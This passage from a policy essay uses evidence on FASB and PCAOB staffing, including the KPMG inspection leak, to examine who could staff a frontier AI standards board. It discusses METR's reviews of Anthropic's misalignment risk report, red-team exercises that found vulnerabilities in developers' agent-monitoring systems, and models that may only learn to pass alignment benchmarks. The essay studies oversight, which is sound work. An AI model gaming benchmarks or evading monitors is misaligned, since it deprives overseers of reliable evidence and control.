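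The letters could reflect the firms' own interests, so two experienced research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose also rated the drafts. The result for financial services members held for the 126 drafts with both kinds of rating. However, the assistants' rubric relied partly on whether a draft used fair values, so this check mostly confirms that boards with financial services members proposed fair-value methods more often.

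Allen and Ramanna expected former auditors, by contrast, to favor standards that produce easily verified figures. Investors can sue an auditor who approves a figure that later proves wrong, and figures that are easy to verify are easier to defend in court. In the main regressions, they found no effect of an auditing background on either score.

They then repeated every regression 39 times, leaving out a different member each time. No single omission overturned the result for financial services members. The null result for former auditors was less stable. When either of two members was left out, one from auditing and one from financial services, some of the regressions showed the expected effect, with boards that had more former auditors proposing standards that drew less concern about reliability. A few results may change by chance in any set of 39 reruns, so this isn't good evidence that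 former auditors favour reliability, but the study doesn't prove that they don't.

A more basic problem is that the share of FASB members who came from audit firms stayed fairly steady over 34 years, averaging about 40%. Regressions of this type need variation, and the FASB never had a period without former auditors.

Financial services members present the opposite difficulty. There were none until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they made up just under 30% of the board, so any other change in accounting over those years could be mistaken for their influence. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that the finance industry's growth may have both gained it seats on the board and created the demand for fair-value rules.

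Investment managers read accounts to decide what to buy, and their trade association supported fair value. If their former colleagues tilted the standards toward fair value, they moved them closer to what an important group of readers wanted. Investment banks are a more concerning case, because they backed fair-value rules for mergers and earn fees from arranging mergers. In either case, the study measures a change in emphasis and doesn't show whether the public was worse off.

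A board member's last employer can be a poor predictor of their decisions. In 2010, Robert Herz, the FASB's chair and a former PwC partner, supported a plan that might have made US banks record all their loans at fair value, though on the account above a former auditor should have been wary of it. Accountancy Age's *Herz's departure could speed up convergence* (2010) reports that he was one of three supporters on what was then a five-member board. His resignation left the board split two to two, and Leslie Seidman, who had dissented, took over as chair. The board later dropped the plan. One person's views can matter a great deal on a small board, even when their background doesn't predict them.

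### What the audit firms asked for

If former auditors did what their old firms wanted, the standards should reflect what the firms asked for in their comment letters. *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) examines these letters on nearly every FASB standard from 1973 to 2006. It compares the firms' concerns about reliability with research assistants' ratings of the same drafts, and looks for periods when the firms complained more than the drafts seemed to warrant.

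The firms complained more when investors sued auditors more often and when the SEC enforced its rules more heavily. They also complained more as mergers and failures reduced their number from eight to four, perhaps because each survivor was a more visible target. They complained less about drafts that used fair values, and less when more of the board came from investment banking and asset management. One possible reason, according to Allen and colleagues, is that the firms supported the board's favourite project to get their way on other issues.

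The three researchers found no sign that the firms were speaking for their clients, who often prefer flexible rules, even on standards specific to one industry, where clients should care most, or on standards that attracted especially heavy lobbying. Two studies from the 1980s, on six proposals each, had also concluded that audit firms lobby mainly for themselves. *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors*, the researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, contrasts this self-interest with the idea of auditors as stewards of the rules. The researchers make no causal claims, and their method assumes that the assistants, who rated old drafts decades later, had no systematic hindsight bias.

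These findings complicate the research on board members' backgrounds. If audit firms adjust their letters to suit the people on the board, the letters are a flawed measure of what those people wrote. The firms' apparent restraint toward boards with more financial services members would make Allen and Ramanna's main result too small. Restraint toward former partners would be a more serious problem, because it would make former auditors look like defenders of reliability even if they had changed nothing in the drafts.

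Audit firms' interests differ from those of the preparers they check, and a frontier AI developer is a preparer. A former METR evaluator on an AI standards board would resemble a former auditor, while a former OpenAI or Anthropic researcher would be closer to Woodford, the Disney executive. Most of the accounting evidence concerns former auditors, so it applies less directly to people who worked for developers.

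### How members vote

*Saying No in Standard Setting*, a conference paper, reports that more than half of the 163 standards the FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 passed with at least one dissent. Members who had been preparers or academics were more likely to dissent than former auditors, though the size of the difference varied with the subject of the standard. Younger members and members near the end of their terms also dissented more.

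Dissent rates don't show why members dissented. A former preparer might vote no because a standard would burden companies or because it was too lenient on them. Former auditors dissented less often, perhaps because they were easier to satisfy or because they had shaped the drafts before the vote. The second explanation deserves some weight because nearly every chair had come from an audit firm.

Members' written reasons are more informative than their votes. *How does the FASB make decisions?* (Jiang, Wang and Wangerin, 2018) studied 211 standards issued from 1973 to 2014, including the dissents. It found some evidence that members' reasons for disagreeing reflect their professional backgrounds. On fair value, the issue where Allen and Ramanna found their clearest result, members' positions depended on the context, and background couldn't fully explain them.

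The same study suggests that large audit firms can influence the board before any vote. When the FASB explained where an issue had come from, it most often named the SEC, the accountants' institute and the large audit firms. Its most common reason for taking on a project was that companies were treating similar transactions differently. A large audit firm sees the books of many companies and will notice such differences early. Its partners can therefore affect what the board works on without anyone leaving the firm, and a rule about who may sit on the board would not change this.

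### Selection for a shared view

Board members drifted away from the groups they came from, which challenges a simple account of alumni influence. Historically, the sponsoring organisations of auditors, preparers and others elected the trustees, who appointed the board. In *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, Chakravarthy (2014) matched 762 votes on 152 standards with the positions sponsors took in their comment letters, so that a former auditor's vote could be compared with the position of the accountants' institute.

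The dividing line in the study is December 1985, when the FASB finished the main part of its conceptual framework, a set of definitions and principles meant to guide later standards. A central question was how to define profit. One approach measures what a company owns and owes, and treats the change over the year as profit. The other matches the year's revenues with the costs of earning them. The first approach fits more naturally with fair values, but it was unpopular when the board was writing the definitions. Chakravarthy quotes a letter from a large audit firm citing a survey in which respondents preferred the matching approach by more than 11 to 1.

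Members appointed after the framework voted less like their sponsors and more like one another than earlier members had. This change was associated with standards that favoured the assets-and-liabilities approach. Dissent also became rarer and changed direction. In 149 votes on 22 fair-value standards, members explicitly called for even more use of fair value in all but one of their dissents.

Chakravarthy's robustness tests count against the explanation that new members absorbed the board's outlook after they arrived. So does a comparison of people who had signed sponsors' comment letters, ten of whom later joined the board. Before their appointment, those who joined after the framework had been more favourable to the FASB's proposals than signatories whom the trustees never picked, while those who joined earlier had been less favourable. The trustees seem to have begun choosing people who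 already agreed with the board, though ten people is a very small sample.

Chakravarthy considers alternative explanations. The trustees deliberate in private, so outsiders can't tell whether they passed over supporters of the matching approach or whether those supporters declined the job because they expected to be outvoted. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many American lenders failed, may have both increased official demand for fair values and brought financial services members onto the board.

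*Ideological diversity in standard setting* (Chakravarthy, 2018), the version published four years later, compares 1973–1986 with 1987–2007. It attributes the growing distance from sponsors mainly to former auditors and former preparers. Sponsors objected to standards more often in the second period, and regressions link all of that increase to how much the standards relied on the framework.

The two groups with the most obvious ties moved away from the organisations that represented them and toward a method that many of their former colleagues disliked, which is encouraging for anyone worried about loyalty to old employers. But it's rather alarming if the worry is shared blind spots, because the board could recruit from audit firms, companies, universities and investment houses and still end up with members who made the same mistakes. In the earlier numerical illustration, this is a higher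 correlation between members' errors, which adding more members can't fix.

### How much of premise 3 is left

A member's background seems to matter somewhat. Members give reasons that fit their earlier careers, and boards with more people from investment firms leaned toward fair value. But the evidence is weak that this shifts standards toward a former employer's interests. The main test of former auditors found no effect, though its data could easily have missed a modest one. Former preparers are in the position most like that of former developer staff, but the studies measure how often they dissented and give little idea of whom the dissents would have helped.

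Selection is a serious rival explanation for nearly all of these results. Trustees who want a fair-value board will appoint people who believe in fair value, and many of those people will have worked in investment firms. If the same trustees chose from a different pool of candidates, the members' CVs might change while the standards stayed much the same. Allen and Ramanna say they can't separate members' own convictions from the forces that put them on the board. Chakravarthy comes closer to doing so by looking at what members wrote before their appointment.

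Lobbying is easier, in principle, to separate from board members' own preferences. Comment letters arrive after the board has published a draft, so Allen and Ramanna studied drafts to observe members' preferences before the letters could change them. But the firms can still make their case privately before a draft is published, and they can press the trustees about appointments. If that pressure succeeds, lobbying affects who is selected for the board, and the effects of lobbying and selection can't be separated.

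So only a weaker form of premise 3 holds. Drafters' earlier work probably influences what they notice and value, but the direction of that influence is hard to predict from who employed them. In accounting, it sometimes favored the people who read the accounts. The weaker premise is not enough to support the staffing argument, since the members' professional background alone does not mean a board is captured.

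The result gives limited comfort about AI, however. The FASB could draw on several audit firms and thousands of companies, whose interests often conflicted, and its members gave up their jobs and many of their investments. A board drawn mostly from three or four developers would have much less disagreement among its members. None of the accounting studies covered a board on which former preparers held most of the seats, so they can't rule out that such a board would write the rules preparers want.

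## Movement of staff between the US audit regulator and the audit firms

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, is a harder case than the FASB. The FASB writes rules for every company at once, while most PCAOB staff examine one named audit firm at a time and look for mistakes in its work. Many of them learned auditing at the firms they inspect, and the same few firms are likely to be their next employers. An inspector who wanted to please a past or future employer could leave one criticism out of one report, and hardly anyone would know.

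George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, describes the inspections on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers (the auditors' records of what they checked) for a sample of audits, and the PCAOB publishes a report on the firm. The most serious finding is that the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. The share of inspected audits with this finding, called the deficiency rate, is the most widely used measure of a firm's performance.

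### Two accountants on a board of five

By law, exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members must be current or former certified public accountants. An accountant may chair the board only after five years out of practice (SEC, 2025).

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and replaced most of it in 2026. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner (Thomson Reuters, *SEC names new PCAOB chairman and board members marking leadership shift*). The only member who stayed on was George Botic, whom CFO Dive calls a PCAOB "lifer" because he joined soon after its creation. These two presumably fill the accountants' seats, since the others came from elsewhere in government. Mark Calabria was the chief statistician at the White House budget office, and Steven Laughton spent more than 30 years at the Treasury before advising an earlier PCAOB board member. Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the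 federal credit union regulator, completed the board in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). Laughton's term ran out on 24 October. The SEC had already advertised his seat, on the condition that applicants had never been certified public accountants (Ervine, 2026).

James Doty, a former PCAOB chair, thought that even two accountants on the board were too many. He told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, that this put the profession "one vote away from domination". POGO's *Captured* reports his view that board members could get accounting expertise from their staff.

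But the limit does not apply to the staff, many of whom come from the same firms. In November 2019, POGO searched LinkedIn and found more than 340 people who listed the PCAOB as their current employer and a Big Four firm as a former one. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* puts this at more than 40% of the 838 staff the PCAOB had budgeted for that year. Over 160 people at the Big Four had previously worked for the PCAOB. Half of the current employees who had moved directly between the PCAOB and a Big Four firm showed a gap of two months or less between the two jobs.

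The count is rough. POGO acknowledges that it covers only people whose profiles it could find and open, which would make the true share higher. Former staff who never updated their profiles would make it lower, and the budgeted number of staff may differ from the actual number. The total also doesn't distinguish between someone who spent two years at Deloitte after university and a partner with 30 years' experience. The PCAOB has since had to cut its staff substantially. Even so, no plausible correction would make the Big Four a minor source of its staff.

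The chief auditor's job, which involves setting and interpreting auditing standards, is the closest to a standard setter's. According to POGO, Thomas Ray came to the PCAOB from KPMG and later returned there. His successor, Martin Baumann, had spent 33 years at PwC, and Megan Zietsman, who followed in 2018, was a Deloitte partner. Baumann asked POGO who the board could hire besides people who had trained and worked as auditors.

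One answer is to employ people the regulator has trained itself. Barbara Vanich, who left the chief auditor's post in July 2026, had been at the PCAOB for more than 17 years (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Chief Auditor to Step Down*). Botic's career there is even longer. A new standard setter for frontier AI would have no such long-serving staff in its first decade.

POGO thinks the ties to the firms help explain some weak decisions. The PCAOB kept many of the industry-written rules it had inherited and never required companies to change audit firms periodically. Under guidance it issued in May 2019, a firm that breaks the rules on independence from a client can still present itself as independent in certain circumstances, if the firm and the client's directors agree that it remains objective. POGO is right to look at decisions, but it doesn't compare the PCAOB with a differently staffed body. Lynn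 Turner, one of the harshest critics of the guidance, was also a former Big Four auditor.

PCAOB staff face some limits on handling matters that affect a former employer, but these limits end after 12 months. In 2018, one of the investigators of a whistleblower's complaint about PwC had worked at the firm for ten years and left eight years earlier. POGO offers no evidence that the investigator was lenient, but the whistleblower lost faith in the inquiry after learning of the investigator's history at PwC.

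Other research supports some limit of this kind. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that favouritism toward a former employer fades over time. A study of the SEC's reviews of company filings found that even indirect revolving-door connections weakened the reviews. Blumberg's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that one of the study's researchers still sees a clear advantage in hiring from industry, because such people know where the risks are.

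### The KPMG leak

In 2013, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined. To improve its results, KPMG began recruiting people who knew how the inspections worked. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) describes the misconduct that allegedly followed.

Brian Sweet was an associate director in the PCAOB's inspections group until April 2015. Before leaving to become a KPMG partner, he downloaded confidential inspection material. The move more than doubled his pay, to $525,000, according to POGO. At KPMG, Sweet told his supervisors what he had taken and which clients the PCAOB intended to inspect that year. He later testified that David Middendorf, the head of the firm's national office, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf said he had asked Sweet to share only what Sweet was allowed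 to share.

Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, gave Sweet access to more material before she too left for KPMG that August. Jeffrey Wada, a third inspector who was still at the PCAOB, allegedly gave Holder the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2016 and, in January 2017, a preliminary list for that year. By then the PCAOB had again passed him over for promotion, and he sent Holder his résumé, according to the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader and KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty*.

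KPMG used the lists to decide which of its audits to review again. The SEC alleged that Middendorf, Sweet, Holder and two other partners reviewed the working papers for at least seven banks. According to the Justice Department, the firm strengthened its papers and sometimes did work its auditors had originally left undone. KPMG had issued its audit reports by then, so investors were relying on them. Sweet testified that the 2016 audits were still within a 45-day window in which a firm may add to its files without flagging the changes. In one of these reviews, KPMG found problems so serious that it changed the conclusion of its audit.

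The scheme ended in February 2017, after Sweet told audit teams outside the group that inspectors were coming. One auditor was appalled and reported it, and KPMG started an internal investigation.

KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order against it and paid a $50 million penalty, only partly for the leak. KPMG auditors had also shared answers to internal training exams, and some had lowered the pass mark (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

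The criminal case later failed on a point of law. Four of the six accountants had pleaded guilty, and a jury had convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, which requires taking property. In 2022 an appeals court decided in a separate case that advance information about an agency's planned regulation was not property. In December 2023 the government conceded that it had not shown the inspection plans to be property either (King & Spalding, 2023, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*). By March 2024 the government had dropped the indictments of Middendorf and Wada, and a judge had vacated the other four convictions, including that of Holder, who had already served eight months in prison (Bloomberg Government, 2024, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*). KPMG's admissions to the SEC still stand, but prosecutors would find it harder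 to prosecute a similar leak as fraud.

The PCAOB responded with a cooling-off period that barred senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspect, as MLex's *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* reports. A year is long enough for an inspection list to go out of date. Thomas Whittle, Sweet's supervisor at KPMG, recalled telling Sweet that he was most valuable when he arrived and would become less valuable as the PCAOB's staff and concerns changed.

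The one-year bar would probably have done less to stop Wada, who leaked the lists while he was still at the PCAOB and hoping for a job. Having to wait for the job would not have removed the temptation. A former inspector would also still know how inspectors think after the year ended, and a firm could legally pay for that knowledge.

### What former inspectors do for audit firms

*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) studies the large firms as a group, which is a better basis for judging hundreds of job moves than six people connected with one firm. It finds that firms hired more former PCAOB staff after inspections that reported more deficiencies, and that firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies in later inspections. But it finds no significant link between these hires and better audits. The paper concludes that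 former PCAOB staff know how to perform and document work in a way that satisfies inspectors, which may not make clients' accounts any more reliable.

An earlier version of the same study made the hiring look better. *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, published in 2019 by the researchers' business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes that version, which used the inspections themselves to judge whether audits had improved. The researchers traced 104 people from inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB to senior posts at the 11 largest firms, and collected data on 2,361 inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, rather than nine, hired roughly one extra person from the PCAOB over the next 18 months, about double the usual number.

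In that version, inspection results improved in the year after the recruits joined, not in the year they joined. The researchers took this as a sign that the recruits were training colleagues, because a stolen list would have helped at once. They also looked at people the firms had hired from the FASB, who know accounting but not how the PCAOB inspects. Firms did not hire more of them after bad inspections, and hiring them was not linked to better results.

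The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. KPMG kept receiving new lists after Sweet had left the PCAOB, so a leak can also help in later years. A firm that has just had an unusually bad inspection will also tend to do better next time, whoever it hires.

Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024) found in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* that firms that hired former PCAOB staff had fewer clients that later had to correct their published accounts. These firms also gave more accurate opinions on the internal controls of high-risk clients. Maex explains in George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* that inspectors see the methods of many firms, while a partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only that firm's approach and a few clients.

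The two studies measure audit quality differently, which may explain why they disagree. Both report associations that recruitment may not have caused, since a firm under pressure to improve is presumably changing other things too. It seems clear that former PCAOB staff bring the firms something of value, but less certain that investors benefit much from it.

Maex prefers stronger safeguards on staff exchanges to fewer exchanges, and suggests the SEC's accounting fellowships as a model. Fellows join for a limited time and must cut all ties with their employers. But POGO found a history of fellows returning to their old firms. Wes Bricker left PwC for a fellowship, returned to PwC, left again for the SEC, where he became chief accountant, and then rejoined PwC as vice chair. For someone like Bricker, the fellowship differed little from a secondment in practice, although the two are formally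 different.

Former audit partners also join their old firms' clients, and some sit on the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the auditor. A study of 4,906 companies over nine years found that in an average year about 6% had a committee member who used to be a partner at the firm auditing them. These companies were 21% less likely to misstate their results, and their audits cost less, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study Finds Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big Four Alumni* (2019).

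Careful companies may be more likely to appoint former partners to their audit committees, so the former partners may not fully explain the higher audit quality. Still, earlier research had linked former partners to lower audit quality when they became managers at a client. The researchers attribute the difference to the job. An audit committee wants accurate accounts, as the auditor should, while a manager may be pushing for aggressive accounting that the manager's former firm is reluctant to challenge. If they are right, the same knowledge of the audit firm can help or harm investors, depending on the incentives in the new job.

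### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. They were better than the year before, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Kramer's figures for the Big Four show how large the change was:

| Inspection year | Deficiency rate, Big Four together | Deficiency rate, EY |
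|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

KPMG had the highest deficiency rate of the four firms in 2025, at 13%, but even that was lower than any of the four had in 2024. With 64 inspected audits at each firm, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Kramer puts the odds that random variation produced EY's fall at 1 in 6,000. But the PCAOB could have picked easier audits in 2025, which would lower the rates even if the firms had not improved.

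The firms may really have improved. Their results were getting better before 2025, and for years they had been hiring people who knew what inspectors look for. But Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB also released a staff study analysing the smaller gains it reported the year before, but released nothing similar this time.

Kramer suspects that someone removed findings before publication. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the board can change the draft. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the board's version. The previous year's four reports all carried the same date in February, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. This might mean that the board took longer over objections from PwC and EY. Kramer thinks the board is a likelier source of changes than the SEC, because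 the PCAOB would normally have posted a redacted report on its website during an SEC review. Kramer says all this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

EY improved the most in the 2025 inspection results, and the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from any challenge EY made, and is surprised that neither body has said that they did. The chair took office only in February 2026, so any influence on the results would probably have come after the inspectors had done most of their work.

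Politics may explain the recent changes at the PCAOB better than anyone's former employer does. The SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board, and SEC chair Paul Atkins promised that the new members would bring "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". In June the PCAOB's chair outlined plans to revamp the inspections and a new quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A board of economists and lawyers could have made the same changes, so limiting the number of accountants was no protection if the SEC wanted lighter inspections.

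### Why drafters are in a different position from inspectors

People who write standards have fewer chances to do favours than inspectors. A standard applies to every firm, and if the board publishes a draft first, rivals and other readers can object to a clause that helps one company. Drafters also have no list of upcoming inspections to leak. But they know early what a rule is likely to require, and a frontier developer could use that information to plan its tests or its lobbying. The 2022 ruling that undid the KPMG convictions was about this kind of information.

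The finding by Hendricks and colleagues is easier to apply to standards. Audit firms learned from former inspectors how to satisfy an inspection. Similarly, a developer that hired a former drafter would learn what a rule was meant to catch and what its wording permits. It could then comply with a rule on elicitation while running a test too short to reveal much. A duty of confidentiality would not prevent this, because it would not involve a leak.

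Bias in a standard would also be harder to notice than bias in inspections, because a weak standard would not produce an unusual result to compare with earlier years. Kramer could question the 2025 inspections because the PCAOB publishes comparable results every year, and one of those results looked wrong.

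## Where the expertise to judge frontier AI sits

The PCAOB has always been able to find people who understand auditing, though many of them come from the same four firms. A standard setter for frontier AI might struggle to find anyone with the equivalent expertise. Premise 1 of the staffing argument is that sound standards need working knowledge of frontier evaluation. Premise 2 is that nearly everyone with that knowledge has ties to a developer. A reporting standard draws on at least seven kinds of knowledge, several of which have little to do with AI, but both premises treat the knowledge it needs as one thing that a person either has or lacks.

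### What the drafters would need to know

| Kind of knowledge | What a drafter would use it for | Supply outside the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) | Saying when a test may stop | Small |
| Training and internal use | Deciding which models and uses a report must cover | Almost none without a developer's permission |
| Safeguard testing | Saying what counts as evidence that a safeguard works | Small |
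| Statistics and measurement | Setting rules on sample sizes and ranges | Plentiful |
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity | Judging whether test tasks resemble real attacks | Plentiful, though few specialists also know AI |
| Audit method | Wording a requirement so that someone can check it | Plentiful |
| Drafting disclosure rules | Closing loopholes | Plentiful |

Judging Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes most of these at once. About twelve pages argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) One step in the argument concerns how those models were trained, and an appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of them. A careful outsider could follow the reasoning and check the arithmetic, but would not know whether the account of training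 had left out something important.

The outsider there lacks information, which a board can get through a legal right or an agreement without hiring anyone from a lab. One example is a dispute over how Anthropic reported the boost that AI gave to its research speed. Its public August report described the boost as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anyone with the private report could have seen this. A rule requiring developers to publish the estimate and its range would have fixed the problem,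 and someone who drafts financial disclosures could have written that rule.

Some outsiders have the skill needed to test safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026, both of which required the developer to give the testers access. In one, a METR employee attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses.

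Of the skills a drafter could learn outside the frontier developers, elicitation is the scarcest. Anyone with enough computing power can practise it on models with downloadable weights, by retraining them and giving them tools. But these models trail the best closed ones, and people who practise on them do not learn how much a developer's in-house software adds. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better "harness", the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

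So premise 1 is true of the board and its staff as a group, but not of each person. Someone among them must have run serious evaluations, while most of the other work needs people from older professions. These two groups may find it hard to work together. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes one community that understands evidence, independence and professional scepticism, and another that understands how AI systems fail. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, thinks neither has yet engaged seriously enough with the other's work.

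A board with only one elicitation expert would also have the deference problem described earlier, because its other members could not tell when that expert was wrong. Two or three experts who learned the work in different places would be much safer.

### The pool outside the developers

Expertise in testing frontier models "has increasingly consolidated within the private sector", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its three writers, two of them former AI officials at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute, expect such talent to be an oversight body's scarcest resource. This is hard to measure because frontier evaluation has no licence or register, whereas state boards can identify the hundreds of thousands of licensed public accountants in the United States. Brown says clients cannot tell from the outside which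 firms can do the work.

Far more people outside the frontier developers seem able to discuss frontier oversight than have tested frontier models for a living. The author list of the proposal for frontier AI audits by Brundage and colleagues is rough evidence of this. None of the 48 authors listed a frontier developer as their affiliation. They came from universities, research institutes, an AI insurance company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, among others. At least four, including Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Only six were from METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, whose main business is examining advanced models. People who co-write a policy paper are not a random sample, and some of the others have surely run evaluations too.

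METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, is the most prominent of the three. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. In August 2026 it reported donor commitments of around $71 million over six months. That is generous for a non-profit, but only about a seventh of the annual revenue at which the main duties in California's law apply to a developer.

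Apollo Research, a London group known for testing whether models deceive, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The academics Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, a non-profit. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

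Developers can pay staff partly in shares, which a non-profit or a university cannot match. Outsiders also depend on developers for access, which companies grant one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations writers. An academic without access can still study measurement, but may never see how a developer tests its newest model.

Critics think these ties make METR unfit to check a developer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only powers over Anthropic that Anthropic can take back. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have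 to step aside.

The complaints about staffing and power concern checking a company, which a standard setter would not do. The complaint about independence does apply to a standard setter. Friendships can make a developer's view seem reasonable, as Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. But a former METR employee on a standards board would no longer need those relationships for the job if the law gave the board its own right to information.

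Many bodies already draw on METR, which is a less obvious difficulty. It has a contract to assist the European AI Office, partners with and receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute, and belongs to a US government consortium and a California task force on cybersecurity. METR says many developers have adopted safety policies based on an approach it prototyped. If METR has a blind spot, regulators and developers may well share it. A board that hired one person from METR, one from a European agency and one from a developer's safety team could look diverse and still repeat METR's mistakes.

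Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "tied" means. If it means a current job or shares at a developer, the premise is too strong, since METR alone employs people who have neither and know the work well. If past jobs, close friendships and a need for access all count, the premise is probably close to true for anyone with recent experience of frontier elicitation. But those ties are weaker, so the argument would need support for premise 3 that covers them too, showing that they also tilt a standard.

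### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) guessed that the claim was right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

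They reached this view through a review they describe as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally skilled reviewers with only the published report would probably have judged the monitoring too generously.

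The review is good evidence that outsiders can find the weak points in a developer's argument. It doesn't prove that the reviewers judged the risk correctly, because no later event has shown whether the risk was low. Barnes had worked at two developers, so we can't infer from it how well a team with no lab experience would have done.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified a few points but kept its conclusions. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

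These reviews count against the idea that evaluators with ties to developers always go easy on them. But in October METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and criticised the support for it, which is less awkward for a company than a finding that the risk is high. Nobody yet knows how METR and a developer with a veto would handle such a finding, and the public might not find out, since a successful veto would prevent the review from being published.

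Even developers may lack some of the knowledge a standard needs. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. If Cotra is right, a board that hired more people from developers would gain useful experience of failed tests, but no established method to write into a standard.

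On the hardest questions, insiders and outsiders are both unsure, though insiders have seen more of the evidence. This weakens the staffing argument a little.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Deeper access began in the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

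According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company followed in November with four outside assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators may publish.

| Work | Outsiders | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | Three METR contributors | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
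| Study of research speed at Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people, over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Embedded access at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Cannot veto, but can require redactions in set categories |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

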